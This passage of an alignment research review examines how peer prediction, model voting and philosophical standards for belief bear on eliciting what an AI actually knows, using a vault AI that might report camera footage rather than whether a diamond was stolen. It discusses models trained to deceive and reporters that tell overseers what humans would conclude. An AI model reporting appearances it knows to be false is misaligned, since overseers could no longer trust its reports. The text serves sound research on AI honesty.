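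The number of effective votes doesn't determine how well a panel does. The panel in *SynthAVE* had fewer than three effective votes but beat each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, since if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

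A model's agreement with itself is not much more reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers collected by 53 graduate students, with 50 samples for each question. Agreement among samples always predicted correctness to some extent, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, but it was least useful for the most consistent model, GPT-4.1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding found a similar pattern in newer Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as often as expected. A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make shared errors look more common than they are.

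Disagreement may be more useful than agreement. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how probable the first model's answer is under a second model and treats low probability as a sign of a likely error. This can catch the first model's confident mistakes, but not mistakes that both models make.

### Why training might do better than voting

Voting uses the models' existing answers, while training on a peer score changes them. If models know a fact but don't report it, voting can't recover it, but training might. Qiu and colleagues' training recovered such knowledge from a model that had learned to deceive. If the models sincerely share a mistake, a reward for predicting one another won't correct it. The polling studies can't distinguish these cases because they didn't test whether models used the right answer elsewhere. Their results are therefore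 stronger evidence against trusting a consensus than against using peer prediction as a training signal.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that unequal knowledge favors the truth. A participant who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so its answer helps an expert predict the others' answers. A less informed participant's answer doesn't help predict the better informed one's. In the illustration, suppose one model reads the hidden fact with 99% accuracy and its peer with 80%. If both report it, their reports share 0.27 bits instead of 0.10, still well below the 0.86 bits shared when both report appearances.

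Longer answers help more. A model could write that the diamond is gone but the footage will look normal, which would help an expert predict both peers that report the hidden fact and peers that report appearances. This answer scores 0.10 bits with the first kind of peer and 0.86 bits with the second, while an answer that gives only the appearances scores 0 and 0.86. In this example, full disclosure never scores lower, and it scores higher if some peers report the hidden fact.

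The vault's owners can see the footage, so they could also compare only questions whose footage looks similar. If the score subtracts agreement on different questions, models that report appearances then score zero, because they agree as often on different questions as on the same one. Models that report the hidden fact still score 0.18. This works only for appearances that the owners know to hold constant.

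Using different kinds of models reduces shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. Combining the two kinds gave the most accurate vote on one set of questions, but on another the three strongest models did better alone. Models that make different mistakes about chemistry may still all have learned from human writing what people find convincing, so diversity may help less in distinguishing true answers from those that only seem true.

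Better ways of combining answers run into the same difficulty. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) weights each model by the log-odds of its accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second kind but not three. Where accuracies are unknown, the paper estimates them from how the models' answers are correlated, and its methods consistently beat majority voting on standard benchmarks. Its main theorems assume that models err independently given the truth, though it extends the theory beyond this case. If both models in the illustration reported appearances, anyone who assumed independence would infer from their 98% agreement that each was right about the diamond 99% of the time, when each would actually be right half the time.

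Agreement can nevertheless bring out knowledge that people lack. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that a single model can easily predict from one another. One task was to tell from two blog posts which author was a man. People were right only 60% of the time, and the method drew out more of the model's ability than their labels did. The method did no better than chance at finding an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference didn't stand out to the model. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many different probes to find the truth when something else stood out more, but this helped in only some of their tests.

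### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by testing models that know a planted fact which human-like judgement gets wrong. For example, they could train several models on documents about invented bridges, including the results of secret load tests, then show the models an inspection report for each bridge and ask whether it is safe. They would write the reports so that a sensible reader's conclusion is unrelated to the test result. Before asking about safety, they would confirm that the models use the test results in other tasks, such as forecasting which bridges will close.

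They then train the models on a peer score, varying the share of models that answer from the load tests at the start. The illustration shows the expected result if the score rewards agreement above chance and the models read the reports with 99% accuracy.

| Accuracy of the models' knowledge of the load tests | Share of peers that must report the tests before doing so pays more |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73% |
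| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 50% |

Training should push the group towards the inspection reports when the share is below these thresholds, and towards the load tests when it is above them. If the researchers compare only bridges with similar reports, any share above zero should be enough to push the group towards the load tests.

They would also need a control group that receives the same reward for every answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, while people with no incentive to be truthful were more truthful. Models might likewise start out honest and become less so under the score. If the models instead moved towards answers based on the load tests, even when few gave such answers at first, some factor missing from the illustration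 must favor the truth. Perhaps models find it easier to state what they know than to work out what a reader would conclude.

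## Whether a model has a determinate belief to report

Saying that the vault AI knows the diamond is gone assumes that something inside it counts as believing this. If nothing does, there is no honest answer for training to elicit. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, so in their proofs they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. Christiano and colleagues also work without a formal definition and don't expect one until someone has solved the problem.

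### Why a good predictor might model hidden causes

A language model might keep track of truths because they help it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, responding to critics who say a model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. In their view, the critics confuse what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution similarly selected people for reproducing, yet people keep track of many truths because doing so helps them reproduce.

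Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Although the network was scored only on its move predictions, they found that its activations represented the position of the pieces. When they edited this representation, the network predicted moves that fit the edited board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, including the hidden variables that influence its reward. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable regardless of the others' values, and random mixtures of these interventions.

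One such mixture could reveal a probability in the vault AI's model. Suppose a researcher wants to find a, the probability the AI assigns to the footage still showing a diamond after a thief has removed the real one. The AI must predict "diamond" or "no diamond", and earns a reward of 1 if the footage matches. The researcher tells it that a thief has removed the diamond with probability q, and that otherwise a fault has blanked the screen. Predicting "diamond" then has the higher expected reward when qa is above 0.5. If the AI switches to "diamond" as q rises past 0.625, then a = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

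Besides requiring that the agent's choice doesn't affect what determines its reward, the theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent does well under all these changes to every variable in the environment, when it knows which change has occurred.
- At least one change to the environment would alter the best policy.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. In one exception, a hidden variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average, so the best choice never depends on it.

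A predictor tested only on familiar footage need not meet the first condition. That footage shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is there, so a predictor that has learned only how images follow one another can score as well as one that models the diamond.

Adding robberies to the training data may not help much. In the earlier robbery example, the picture had a 3% chance of slipping and revealing an empty pedestal. A predictor that understood the picture but had no idea whether the thief would take the diamond would put this chance at 1.5%. Its expected logarithmic score would be only about 0.006 lower than if it had predicted 3%. If the picture could never slip, the predictor's score wouldn't be lower at all.

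### Goals about the diamond and goals about the footage

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do affect the world. They give an agent a choice between two goals, such as having an action succeed at most k times in a long series of tries, or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If it changes its choice when k is about four fifths of the tries, it must put the chance of success at about 80%. The error in a probability P worked out this way is at most

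√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and its chance of success on each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. But if an agent is good only at goals it must reach immediately, its choices put no useful limits on these probabilities.

This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption. The result holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent. However, the goals must concern the hidden states, and an agent may reach a goal without realizing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world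 that produces them.

This is a serious limitation for the vault. The theorem would apply if the owners knew the AI was good at goals such as keeping the diamond on its pedestal for ten nights, but from the footage they can establish only that it is good at keeping a diamond on camera.

The theorems also do not establish how an agent stores what it knows. They show that a researcher could reconstruct a model of the world from the agent's choices. The same reconstruction would work on an enormous table that lists the right choice for every situation, even though no entry in the table states where the diamond is.

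### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The state should match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. In the vault example, the state should indicate that the diamond is there on ordinary days when it is. But a state could meet this requirement by tracking some other property that coincides with truth in the test questions. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that judged simple statements of fact with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%.

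Coherence requires the state to obey the rules of logic and probability. The AI's probabilities for "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" should add up to 1, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the probability the AI assigns it. The AI also shouldn't consider "the diamond is gone and the alarm is off" more likely than "the diamond is gone". Researchers can check these conditions without knowing where the diamond is.

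Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects. A method that finds the AI's beliefs about the diamond should also find its beliefs about the guards or the weather. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that language models could represent truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical. A model that holds different kinds of belief in different places could still meet the standard if researchers learn where to look for each kind.

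The last standard is use, which requires that the model rely on the state to produce its outputs. Researchers can test this by editing the state, as in the jeweler forecast example. A thorough test is hard because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. True beliefs, for example, make an honest model more informative but make a deceptive model better at deceiving.

A state that represents what people would conclude could meet the first three standards, because it is accurate on ordinary days, people's conclusions can be coherent, and the same method might read their conclusions about many subjects. Use is the most helpful standard here, because editing that state shouldn't change the forecast about the jeweler.

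Sometimes a state meets the standards only in part. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so it is unclear whether it believed that the tower was in Rome.

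### When people and the model divide the world differently

Even a model with definite beliefs may have none that corresponds to the question people ask. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables.

The predictor in the earlier example tracks what is at each point in space. It has no single variable that means "in the vault", but it is clear how to get the probability of that claim from the variables it does have. If it gives a 2% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal, a 3% chance that it is elsewhere in the vault and a 95% chance that it is in the thief's pack, then it gives a 5% chance that the diamond is in the vault.

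The translation is less clear if the thief replaces 1% of the diamond's original atoms each night with identical ones. Even if the predictor tracks every atom perfectly, at least three rules could connect its variables to the question "Is the diamond there?"

| The diamond is there if... | Ordinary day | Ordinary theft | After 30 nights | After 70 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond of the right shape is on the pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
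| Most of the original atoms are on the pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| All of the original atoms are on the pedestal | Yes | No | No | No |

The rules agree about ordinary days and ordinary thefts, so training on those cases can't determine which rule the reporter should use. The predictor is not uncertain about anything that happened, so if its reporter answered "50%", people would wrongly infer that it didn't know what the thief had done.

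Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle such cases, but they expect it to explain correctly why things look the same. In their example, someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. People can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, the vault's owners could ask whether anyone had replaced any part of the diamond.

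This works less well when people's concepts rest on a mistaken theory. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI could reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real explains the pattern. It should not say so if someone had poisoned the guests instead. In less typical cases, the concept may be too vague for there to be a right answer.

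A model might also use broader concepts than people do. An AI could forecast social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any particular person believes. It might be able to work out what one person believes, but it wouldn't already contain that answer. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose concepts are neither broader nor finer versions of human ones. Chalmers adds that some of a model's beliefs may have no equivalent in any human language, so researchers might need new notation to record them.

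### What counts as an unscored belief

Whether a scoring rule can miss a belief depends partly on what a belief is. Two philosophers' approaches to identifying people's beliefs have counterparts for AI. Donald Davidson tried to work out beliefs from behavior alone, while David Lewis allowed an interpreter to use every physical fact about a person, including what happens in the brain.

Suppose we define a model's belief as the best probability for it to report under the available scoring rule. Scoring against the footage made 90% the best report for both the trusting and the suspicious forecaster, so under this definition both believe there is a 90% chance that the diamond is there. A human simulator also counts as honest. The definition removes the problem by treating a belief about the footage as a belief about the diamond.

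A better behavioral definition of belief would include what the model would do under other incentives. The suspicious forecaster would reveal her belief if she had to choose between a bet that pays a dollar if the diamond is there and one that pays a dollar if it is gone. But to pay her, someone has to find out whether the diamond is there. If nobody ever can, and the diamond's location affects nothing else she is rewarded for, this definition may leave her belief undefined.

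Herrmann and Levinstein point out a further difficulty with language models, which can't receive the money they are promised and might not care about it if they could. Training can reward a model, but it may also change the beliefs that researchers want to measure.

Behavior may also fit more than one set of beliefs, as it did for the medical AI that chose between two treatments. Bellot and colleagues define a belief as a probability statement derived from the internal model that represents an agent's behavior. They show that observers can't always infer from behavior in one environment whether the agent considers its decisions harmful or fair. An observer who thinks the agent really uses one of the models that fit its behavior can call the belief hidden. If beliefs are only patterns in behavior, there may be no fact about which model is right.

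If we define belief by internal structure, the suspicious forecaster can have a definite belief that no score based on the footage gives her a reason to report. To find such a belief in a neural network, developers would need tools that read its internal states. But internal structure may not determine what the model believes either. According to Chalmers, many theories hold that a state represents whatever it carried information about in the conditions that shaped it. During training on ordinary days, the same state would carry information about both the diamond and its image on camera. Looking at how the model uses the state could help determine which one it represents, but Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

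Chalmers thinks some disputes about whether AI systems have beliefs are partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief. In a broad sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature. If one internal state guides every forecast that depends on the theft, the vault's owners can ask for the probability in that state without deciding which notion is correct. But suppose the AI's forecast about the jeweler implies a 95% chance that the diamond is gone, while its forecast about the next inspection implies only 40%. The AI then has no single probability for an honest reporter to give, and neither a better scoring rule nor a better tool for reading its internal states could reveal one.
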